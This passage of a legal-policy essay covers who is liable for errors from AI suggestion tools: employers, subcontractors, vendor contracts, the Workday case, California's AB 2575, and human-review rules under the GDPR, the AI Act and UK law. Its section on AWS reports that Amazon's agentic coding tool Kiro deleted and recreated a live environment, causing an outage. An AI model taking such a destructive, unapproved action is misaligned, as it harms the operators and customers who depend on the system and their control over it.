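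Under these rules, genuine review of a tool's recommendations could help an employer show that it tried to avoid discrimination. But employers must also keep data from these systems for at least four years, along with their other personnel records, and an applicant's lawyer could compare the tool's recommendations with managers' decisions. If managers had followed 99% of the recommendations after looking at each for a few seconds, the records would be weak evidence of independent judgement.

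### When a subcontractor's staff use the client's tool

Outsourcing firms employed many of the support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. A customer who got a wrong tax answer from one of them would probably know only the software company's name. By the reasoning in *Moffatt*, that company owes her a duty of care because she is its customer, whoever employs the agent.

The outsourcing firm, as the agent's employer, would normally be vicariously liable for the agent's carelessness. A client is usually not vicariously liable for a contractor's staff, but it can be if it controls how they work. In the English case *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through a duct, damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. One firm employed him, and another firm's fitter supervised him. The Court of Appeal held both firms vicariously liable, in equal shares,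 because both had the right to control what he was doing.

A client that writes the agents' scripts, monitors their chats and sets their targets is in a similar position to the supervising firm. A client that pays for each solved problem and leaves the methods to the contractor can better argue that the contractor alone should answer for a careless agent. Either client can still be directly liable for its own decisions. If the software company knew the tool used outdated documents, it would be at fault for leaving them there even if it had never supervised an agent.

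Control also matters when the agent is harmed. California's discrimination rules treat a temporary agency's worker as an employee of the client for the conditions the client controls, and of the agency for those the agency controls. If an agent unlawfully lost shifts because of a client's scoring tool, the agent would need to find out which firm decided the shifts. The rules also treat a contractor that screens applicants for an employer as an employer in its own right.

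A California law on automated discipline and dismissal, which takes effect in July 2027, defines employers in similarly broad terms. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer is anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls a person's wages, hours or working conditions, and the definition includes labour contractors. A client that sets the pace for a subcontractor's staff could well count as an employer.

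These protections may not reach the people who do the work. Most of the agents in the support study worked in the Philippines, and the discrimination rules generally exclude employees outside California unless the unlawful conduct took place there or decision-makers there approved it. Tests based on control can also discourage a client from working closely with a contractor's agents. If training the agents makes the client look like their employer, its lawyers may advise against it, and the agents will be worse at spotting the tool's mistakes. Direct liability for supplying a tool without adequate training would counter that incentive. The two firms can agree on who finally bears the cost, for example through an indemnity clause, but their agreement does not bind the customer.

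### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage. The *Financial Times*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that it lasted 13 hours and began when engineers let Kiro, an AI coding tool that can act by itself, make changes, and the tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the outage to Reuters but attributed it to user error. In its own statement, Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption.

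Amazon employed the engineers and built the tool, Kiro. GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* pointed out that Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to blame the configuration rather than the product. It would have had more reason to blame the tool if Kiro had come from another vendor.

The two explanations are compatible. On the newspaper's account, the outage happened only because Kiro chose to delete the environment and had the permissions to do so. Amazon argued that the same problem could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. An engineer working by hand with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that the engineer would have chosen to.

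Calling the outage user error also leaves open how much of the fault was the employer's. The Decoder, summarising the *Financial Times*, reported that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers could make such changes without the second person's approval normally required. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. If these reports are right, the company was pressing staff to use the tool before putting an ordinary safeguard in place. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that this outage and an earlier one were "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denied that a second outage had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in the company.

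After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder suggested that this was in tension with the claim of user error. American federal courts do not let a claimant use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. Outside court, one can reasonably conclude from the change that Amazon could have required a second person's approval earlier, but not that omitting this step was careless.

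Amazon's account of another outage, in March 2026, describes something closer to the ordinary use of a suggestion tool. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that four serious incidents had hit the company's retail website in one week. Amazon said only one involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". But it called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a wider effect than it should have.

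It is hard to see how an AI tool's wrong advice could be unrelated to the outage it led to. Even if Amazon's account is right, the company was responsible for the outdated wiki and for the systems that failed to contain the mistake. Roytburg describes an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which a senior vice president acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. The engineer may also have been careless, depending on whether there was time to check the advice and reason to doubt it. Amazon did not discuss either in its statement.

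### Whether liability deters useful tools

Employers reasonably worry that if they must pay for every AI error, they will avoid tools that would do more good than harm. Suppose a company's staff get 500 of 10,000 answers wrong without a tool and 300 with one, each wrong answer costs a customer $100, and a fifth of the errors are due to somebody's carelessness.

| What the employer must pay for | Cost without the tool | Cost with the tool |
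|---|---|---|
| Careless errors only | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Every error | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Every error with the tool, but only careless errors without it | $10,000 | $30,000 |

Under the last rule, the company would pay $20,000 more if it used the tool, although the tool would save its customers $20,000, so it might well decide not to use it. Under either of the other rules, the company has a reason to adopt the tool. Judging errors more harshly when AI is involved deters adoption, and neither vicarious nor direct liability for negligence requires that in principle. In practice, judges or jurors may do it anyway if they treat any AI mistake as proof that the employer was careless.

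Compliance can be expensive even for an employer that makes few mistakes. Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"* reports that the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association warned that a 2025 bill on automated management could discourage firms from adopting technology. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he signed SB 947, which the chamber had opposed because of compliance costs and potential penalties. SB 947's civil penalty is $500 per violation. Small firms may find it harder than large ones to pay for bias testing and legal advice, since much of the cost does not depend on the number of staff.

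In *Watson*, the same four justices had a similar worry, that employers would adopt hidden quotas to avoid ruinous lawsuits over their managers' judgement. But they concluded that the rule would not deter legitimate business practices, because applicants must produce substantial statistical evidence and employers can show that a practice is related to the job.

The main argument for holding employers responsible is that they choose the tool, the training and the workload, and can see patterns of error that no single worker can. They also keep most of the savings when a tool makes staff faster, so if customers or workers bear the losses from mistakes, employers have a financial reason to set the pace too high. Making a support agent pay for mistakes would not correct this, because the agent cannot lower the caseload or replace the tool.

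This reply is less convincing when the employer could not have discovered the problem. A small company that buys a support tool may have no access to the model or its training data, and may have to rely on the vendor's error figures. If the company asked for those figures, tested the tool on its own cases and gave staff time to check the answers, it has a good defence to a direct claim. It may still be vicariously liable for a careless agent, and would then have reason to seek part of the damages from the vendor.

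## What vendors answer for

An employer that has paid for an AI error can try to recover part of the money from the vendor, and the injured person can also sue the vendor directly. Either way, the vendor will probably point out that a worker was free to reject the suggestion. It can use this fact in its contract with the employer and in its defence in court. In medicine, it can also use it to stay outside the rules for medical devices.

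### Contract terms

Contracts for AI tools often contain some of these terms:

- A review clause requires the customer to have a person check the output before using it.
- A disclaimer says that the vendor does not promise accurate output.
- A liability cap limits what the vendor owes the customer, often to the fees for the past year.
- An indemnity clause makes one party pay for the other's legal losses. It can favour either side.

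OpenAI's terms for individual users that took effect in December 2024 required users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. The terms limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Large companies usually negotiate their own terms.

A review clause costs the vendor almost nothing, because the customer pays the reviewer. The vendor can include one without asking how many cases each reviewer has to handle. If a worker then approves a wrong suggestion, the vendor can argue that the customer broke the contract.

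A liability cap binds only the parties that agreed to the contract, so it does not limit the claim of a patient who never signed. Courts also refuse to enforce some terms between companies. California does not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud or wilful injury, and English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

The customer in the tax example has no contract with the vendor and has lost only money. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses unless the two sides have a contract or some other special relationship. She would probably have to claim against the software company that served her, and that company's claim against the vendor would be subject to the cap.

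The American Medical Association's new liability framework criticises vendors' indemnity clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

### Dividing a loss of $100,000

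Suppose a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation, and the patient loses $100,000 in medical bills and earnings. A court finds the nurse 20% at fault for not opening the patient's chart, the hospital 30% for her caseload, and the vendor 50% for releasing an untested update. The hospital is vicariously liable for the nurse, so it covers her $20,000 share as well as its own $30,000. The hospital and the vendor each owe $50,000.

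Their contract can change this:

| Contract between hospital and vendor | Hospital finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant terms | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Vendor owes the hospital at most $20,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Hospital indemnifies the vendor in full | $100,000 | $0 |

These figures assume the patient can collect the full amount from either company, which can then recover the other's share. California roughly follows this rule for bills and lost earnings, but each party there pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The figures also assume that both companies can pay, that the hospital does not seek money from the nurse, and that the contract terms are valid and cover this claim. They leave out legal fees.

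In the second row, the patient collects everything from the hospital, which asks the vendor for $50,000 but gets only $20,000 because of the cap. If the patient had collected the $50,000 directly from the vendor, the cap would have made no difference. An indemnity clause protects the vendor whoever pays first, because the hospital has to reimburse the vendor.

The patient receives $100,000 in every case, but the terms affect who has a reason to prevent the next accident. If a $30,000 test would have caught the faulty update, a vendor facing a $50,000 bill has a financial reason to run it, while one that expects to pay at most $20,000 would save money by skipping it. The hospital would spend $30,000 to avoid losing $80,000, but it cannot test an update it has not seen. A large hospital group might insist on the test or negotiate a higher cap, while a small clinic probably has to accept the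 standard terms.

### Failure to override as a superseding cause

A vendor can also argue that the worker's mistake broke the link between its own fault and the harm. If a court accepts that the failure to override was a superseding cause, the vendor owes the patient nothing, however careless the vendor was. In the example, the hospital would then owe the whole $100,000, the same result as under the indemnity clause.

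Under the usual American rule, a vendor isn't excused just because a worker failed to catch a bad suggestion. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 1965, says that someone who creates a danger normally remains liable when another person fails to prevent the harm, unless the duty to prevent it has shifted to that person. A vendor could cite its review clause as evidence that the duty has shifted.

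A company also cannot easily escape liability for a foreseeable mistake, and research on automation bias gives vendors good reason to expect workers to accept wrong suggestions. A legislative analysis on the nonprofit news site CalMatters describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI and 62% with a deliberately biased model, whether or not they saw explanations of its output.

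It is not extraordinary for a tired worker to approve a plausible suggestion. The vendor's argument would be much stronger if the customer had done something that was. Suppose the vendor finds that its tax module is out of date, switches it off and warns every customer, and one employer switches it back on without telling its staff. A court could reasonably decide that the employer had taken over responsibility for what followed.

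### Doctors as learned intermediaries

Patients usually cannot buy prescription drugs or implants without a doctor, so in most American states a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. Under this rule, called the learned intermediary doctrine, the doctor is supposed to weigh the risks for each patient and pass on what the patient needs to know.

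A vendor of clinical decision support could argue that its tool works in the same way, since a doctor stands between the recommendation and the patient. But a doctor chooses a drug for a particular patient, whereas the hospital usually chooses the software. If the vendor sends its error rates to the hospital's purchasing department, the doctor may never see them. The warning must also be adequate. A doctor learns much more from "this tool often misjudges patients on dialysis" than from "this tool can make mistakes".

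The doctrine concerns warnings, so it does not normally defeat a claim that the product was badly designed. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about an electroconvulsive therapy device, California's Supreme Court also made it easier to sue over inadequate warnings. A patient can succeed even if a better warning would not have changed the doctor's recommendation, but must show that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment. The ruling may help few people harmed by suggestion tools, because patients often do not know that a doctor used one.

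### When clinical software is not a medical device

The doctor's ability to check a recommendation can also keep the software outside American device regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and its recommendations must be for a health professional. The vendor must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

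The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still does not qualify, because the professional may not have time to review its reasoning.

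The exemption gives vendors a good reason to show how their tools reach a recommendation. But the exemption depends on the software's intended use, not on a hospital's caseload. A doctor who has two minutes for each patient could be given the same exempt program as a doctor who has 20. The experiments on explanations found that workers who can see a tool's reasons do not necessarily check them.

An exempt tool can reach patients without FDA review, but its vendor can still be sued. The vendor may have less protection than the maker of a device that passed the FDA's strictest review, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of such devices blocks many state-law claims. Most AI devices go through a less demanding process that gives their makers much less protection.

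### California's AB 2575

In 2026, California came close to banning the superseding-cause defence for clinical tools. An earlier law, AB 316 (California Legislature, 2025), had already barred a related defence by preventing defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the vendor of a suggestion tool has little need for that argument, because it can blame the person who accepted the suggestion.

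Liz Ortega, who chairs the Assembly's labour committee, introduced AB 2575 in February 2026. She told Capitol Weekly, in *AB 2575*, that health workers were in a "double bind" because they got the blame if they followed a wrong output and risked retaliation if they overrode it. The bill addressed both problems.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), covered lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, selected, or deployed" a clinical decision support system. These defendants could not argue that a health worker's failure to override the output was a superseding cause. The words "selected" and "deployed" brought in hospitals as well as vendors. The ban on this argument did not apply to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

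Defendants could still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. They could also show that they had taken reasonable precautions, such as giving the hospital clear disclaimers about the tool's risks and limits. Capitol Weekly reported that AI developers had asked for the provision on precautions.

In the $100,000 example, the vendor could not have used the nurse's mistake to reduce its share from $50,000 to nothing. But it could have argued that she was 60% at fault and that it was only 10% at fault. If a jury agreed, the vendor's share would have fallen to $10,000 and the hospital's would have risen to $90,000. The bill also did not change indemnity clauses. The nurses' union National Nurses United said in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that companies would no longer be able to "scapegoat" a health worker as a defence against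 liability. That overstated the bill's effect, since companies could still have tried to put most of the fault on the worker.

The other main part of the bill barred employers from punishing direct patient care workers "based solely" on whether they overrode or relied on the tool's output. Workers still had to meet the standard of care and follow written policies, except policies that required them to accept the output.

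The California Nurses Association and the California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored the bill. Its supporters included Consumer Watchdog, Health Access California and the state's Osteopathic Medical Board. Its opponents included the California Hospital Association, the California Chamber of Commerce, the technology group TechNet, Kaiser Permanente and the University of California. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, also opposed it, although the national association soon argued that liability should not automatically fall on physicians.

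In its letter to the Senate, *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association argued that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a tool and leave hospitals unable to correct their mistakes. The final text does not support this, because a hospital could still have disciplined a nurse who fell below the standard of care. But the nurse could have complained that the hospital was punishing her for the override, and the hospital would have had to defend itself before the state's Labor Commissioner. Some hospitals might have avoided justified discipline for that reason.

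Lawmakers narrowed the bill repeatedly. An early version required hospitals to give workers and patients detailed information about each tool, and stated that workers should not be penalised for relying in good faith on technology their employer had approved. In April, Ortega agreed to remove the duty to inform patients and the good-faith statement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026). The June text, in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), still gave workers a right to request information about a tool's training data, validation and known risks, but lawmakers had removed that right by the end of August. The bill would still have protected nurses who overrode a tool, but they would have had one less way to find out when they should.

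The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 15 in May. On 28 August, 18 senators voted for it and 10 against, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2575*. The other 12 did not vote, so the bill fell three short of the 21 votes it needed. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed it on 31 August, and the Assembly approved the Senate's changes by 51 to 16 the same day.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. In his message, which CalMatters reproduces in its record of the bill, he made two objections to the rules on retaliation. The first was that the word "solely" would make a violation hard to establish, setting "a higher bar than other retaliation protections". Ortega had accepted that word in April, in amendments meant to address opponents' concerns.

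Newsom's other objection was that the Labor Commissioner would have to judge the standard of care for patients without medical expertise. To prevent this, the bill stated that the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met that standard. But it protected only decisions within a worker's "scope of practice", meaning the work their licence allows. The commissioner might therefore have had to decide whether a nurse was allowed to make a particular decision, though not whether she had made it well. Newsom did not distinguish between these two questions in his message.

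*California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that the message does not mention the ban on the superseding-cause defence. Newsom may or may not have objected to the ban. He could not have signed that part alone, because a California governor can strike out individual spending items but must otherwise accept or reject a bill as a whole. He did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, and that both vetoed bills would have protected health workers.

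California courts can still reject the defence under the ordinary rules, and the veto did not endorse it. However, AB 316 prevents a vendor from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously, while no equivalent law prevents it from arguing that a worker's approval broke the causal link between its product and the harm. A vendor could therefore face less legal risk with a nominal reviewer than with none, even if the reviewer does not make the patient safer.

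### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has gone further than AB 2575 for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

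If a defect and another person's act or omission, such as a nurse's failure to override the tool, both cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person the full amount. In the $100,000 example, the patient could recover everything from the vendor if the tool was defective, and the vendor could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. Only the fault of the patient, or of someone for whom the patient is responsible, could reduce the claim. A contract cannot limit the patient's claim, but hospitals and vendors can agree on how to split the cost.

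The vendor's best defense would be that the tool was not defective, because it was safe if someone reviewed its output as instructed. Courts must consider a product's instructions, but also its reasonably foreseeable use, which could include use by hurried staff. The directive's preamble adds that warnings alone do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

Defects in AI can be hard for an outsider to prove, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

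The main limitation is the kind of harm covered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify on their own. The customer who paid a tax penalty, the family that lost its housing benefit and an applicant whom a biased tool ranked last would need to claim under other laws. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

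Each EU country had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into its own law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. Countries can differ on whether to allow a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may matter for AI systems that fail in unexpected ways. Products already on the market remain under the old rules unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially.

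### *Mobley v. Workday*

American discrimination law offers another way to sue a vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a vendor of personnel software. He says he was rejected every time. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

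Federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include its agents, meaning people or companies that act on its behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley argue that Workday was an agent of its customers. He alleged that they had delegated the traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates to its software. She distinguished the software from a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but which plays no part in the decision. One rejection reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application.

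In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In July, she expanded that group to include people screened by HiredScore, a product from a company that Workday had bought. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated. Workday denies that they do and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

A worker's right to reject a tool's suggestions protects a vendor less under this theory than in a negligence case, because a tool that only recommends candidates can still play a part in the decision. But Workday could more easily argue that employers had kept the job of choosing candidates if recruiters read every application and often disagreed with the tool. Evidence that recruiters approved its rankings in seconds would support Mobley's claim that employers had handed the job over.

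The theory would not help a patient or the customer in the tax example, because it comes from the wording of the discrimination statutes. It could still matter a great deal to vendors of hiring software, because a biased tool can lead a hundred companies, rather than just one, to reject the same person.

### What the vendor can see and control

The vendor's best argument is that it cannot see or control each use of its tool. The housing benefit program may be safe in Nina's quiet office but dangerous in her busy one, and the vendor did not set the caseload in either. It also cannot open the family's file. If it had to pay for every careless approval, it would charge all its customers more, so careful employers would subsidise careless ones.

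This argument is strong when a customer ignores clear instructions or runs the software on its own computers, where the vendor receives no data. It is weaker for many online tools, because the vendor can record how workers respond to suggestions, as it did in the customer support study. A vendor with such records may know more than the workers' managers about how workers treat its suggestions. If it can see that workers approve 99% of suggestions within two seconds, it knows that they are not really doing the review its contract requires.

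The vendor is also usually best placed to know how often its tool is wrong. According to the legislative analysis on CalMatters, a 2022 survey by California's attorney general found that many hospitals relied on vendors' own assurances that their tools were unbiased and had little insight into how the models worked. In 2023, 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from the company that supplied their patient records software. A company like that can compare results across many hospitals and find a pattern of errors that would look like bad luck at any one of them.

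The vendor also designs the screen. It decides whether a recommendation appears before the doctor has looked at the patient's chart, whether the evidence is one click away, and whether rejecting a suggestion takes longer than accepting it. These choices affect how many errors workers catch. If a vendor makes rejection slow, it is partly responsible for the mistaken approvals that result.

According to Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, the American Medical Association argues that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable. This principle is sensible, but it will often make more than one party accountable. The vendor is best placed to prevent a faulty update, and the hospital to prevent an impossible caseload. A contract that moves the whole loss to the hospital leaves the vendor with little financial reason to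 prevent harm.

American health systems carry most of this risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that healthcare providers are the liable party in most states, and described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for more independent systems. He cited Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance, as a sign that vendors might accept some of the liability. Vendors of tools that only make suggestions have less reason to do the same as long as they can point to a doctor who approved the output.

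## Laws that require a person to review the AI's output

Some employers keep a reviewer because the law requires one. Whether such a law protects anybody depends on what legislators want the reviewer to do, which many laws do not specify.

### What a legislator may want from the reviewer

Crootof and colleagues point out that one person can fill several of the nine roles they identify at once. The most obvious role is correcting errors. The reviewer may catch a plain mistake, adjust advice that is sound in general but does not suit an individual, or correct a bias against a group.

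Michigan's unemployment agency let a program called MIDAS accuse people of fraud without human involvement. The program sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check and, if nobody replied, began taking money from their tax refunds and wages. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. Of the accusations that a person had reviewed, 44% were wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not show how much review helped. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate. The state settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every fraud decision.

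A legislator may instead want a reviewer who can give reasons for the decision. A person who has lost a job or a benefit needs to know why in order to contest the decision, and software often cannot explain this well. But a reviewer might also make a bad decision seem more legitimate, even without good reasons for it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved.

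These laws also aim to show respect for the affected person, especially in Europe, where some people regard a human decision-maker as a fundamental right. They argue that a serious decision made by software alone treats someone as an object. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite". A more modest version of the argument is that a human can listen to the person's side and take it into account.

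Legislators may also require review so that there is somebody to hold accountable. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be fair if the reviewer has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Without these, the reviewer is what Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", who bears the legal and moral consequences of a decision that others controlled.

The remaining roles include taking over when a system fails, slowing it down, preserving jobs and helping people use it. A human can also be included only to show that regulators have done something, and Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop now serve this purpose.

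A law that names none of these roles is hard to enforce because each role needs a different test. Suppose the law requires only that a person review every decision. An inspector visits the office where Nina, the invented housing benefit officer, approves 200 recommendations a day. If the aim is fewer errors, the inspector should recheck a sample of her cases. If the aim is to provide reasons, the inspector should ask Nina to explain some decisions. If the aim is respect, the inspector should check whether a family can speak to someone able to change the result. If it is accountability, the inspector should check whether Nina herself can change it. If the law states no aim, the city can produce a log showing that she approved every case and say that it has complied.

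### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a family's housing benefit would meet that condition, but a support agent's reply about timekeeping software would not.

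Three exceptions allow an organisation to let software decide: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards.

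Many countries have copied this approach. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, the word lets an organisation easily avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result and saying that the decision was not solely automated.

European data protection authorities tried to prevent this by issuing guidance that oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Nina's approval in the busy office would probably not count as meaningful oversight, because her supervisor almost never lets her reject a recommendation. The city's decisions would then be solely automated under the law, even though an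 officer had approved each one.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how the rule applies when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only a general explanation, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

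The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had not made the decision, or get one from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

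The judgment matters for suggestion tools because the Court looked at what lenders did with the score, not whether they were free to ignore it. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to "draw strongly" on it. How often a lender follows the score would be an unreliable test on its own, since the score may usually be right. The judgment also may not apply to every vendor, because SCHUFA calculated the scores itself from data it held. If a city runs a purchased program on its own files, the city would normally be the organisation responsible under the GDPR.

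### What the AI Act requires of vendors and employers

Under the GDPR, the main question is whether a decision was automated. The EU's AI Act goes further and specifies what a reviewer needs, but only for "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A tool that only drafts replies for support agents would usually not count as high-risk.

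Article 14 applies to the vendor, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
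- stop the system safely

The vendor can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the employer to take. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in that role. The employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

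The division is sensible, because the vendor designs the screen and the employer sets the workload. In the busy office, Nina's city would break Article 26 by putting her in charge of oversight without the authority to reject a recommendation. It is less clear whether 144 seconds per case would break the law, because neither article sets a minimum time for review, although a court might decide that "support" includes enough time. The vendor could settle the matter by stating in its instructions how long a proper check takes. If the instructions specified six minutes, an employer that allowed 144 seconds would not be following them. But a vendor that wants to advertise large savings has little reason to write such an instruction.

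Requiring vendors to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias is better than nothing. In Skitka's experiments, students who had learned about typical errors followed fewer wrong instructions, though they still followed many.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main general EU rule on reviewing such decisions.

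### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

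The word "meaningful" puts the British regulator's earlier guidance into statute. In 2020, Green notes, the Information Commissioner's Office warned that Article 22 still applied to a decision a human had merely "rubber-stamped". The new law does not say how long the person must spend or what they must look at, but ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

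The UK also now lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. If Nina's city were in the UK, this part of the law would give the family these safeguards only if her approval was nominal rather than meaningful. The city would therefore have a reason to claim that her review was meaningful, and the family could not easily show that she spent only 144 seconds on the case.

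### Four kinds of American provision

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so states have been writing rules for one sector at a time. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorted recent laws and bills into four groups:

- **Simple human review.** A 2025 Virginia law, HB 1642, bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without human involvement.
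- **Worker in command.** The Right to Override Act, a 2025 federal bill, would let health workers override a clinical tool when their professional judgement tells them this is best for the patient.
- **More weight for the worker's own evaluation.** SB 5956, a 2026 Washington bill, would stop schools from disciplining pupils because of an algorithm's prediction unless a person had independently investigated and considered the context.
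- **Protected tasks.** A 2025 Texas law, SB 815, prohibits the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

The laws in the first group require the least. Khan mentions bills that let a business skip disclosing its use of AI if a human reviews the document, so "even a cursory review can become an escape clause". Virginia's rule could have a similar weakness if a glance from an official counts as involvement.

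A right to override the AI is stronger in law, but it does not help a worker who has no time to find the error. The Washington bill addresses this more directly, since it would require a school to investigate before punishing a pupil. Reserving a task for people avoids having to define review, because there is no AI denial for anyone to approve, but the state also gives up any accuracy the software might have added.

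### California's SB 947

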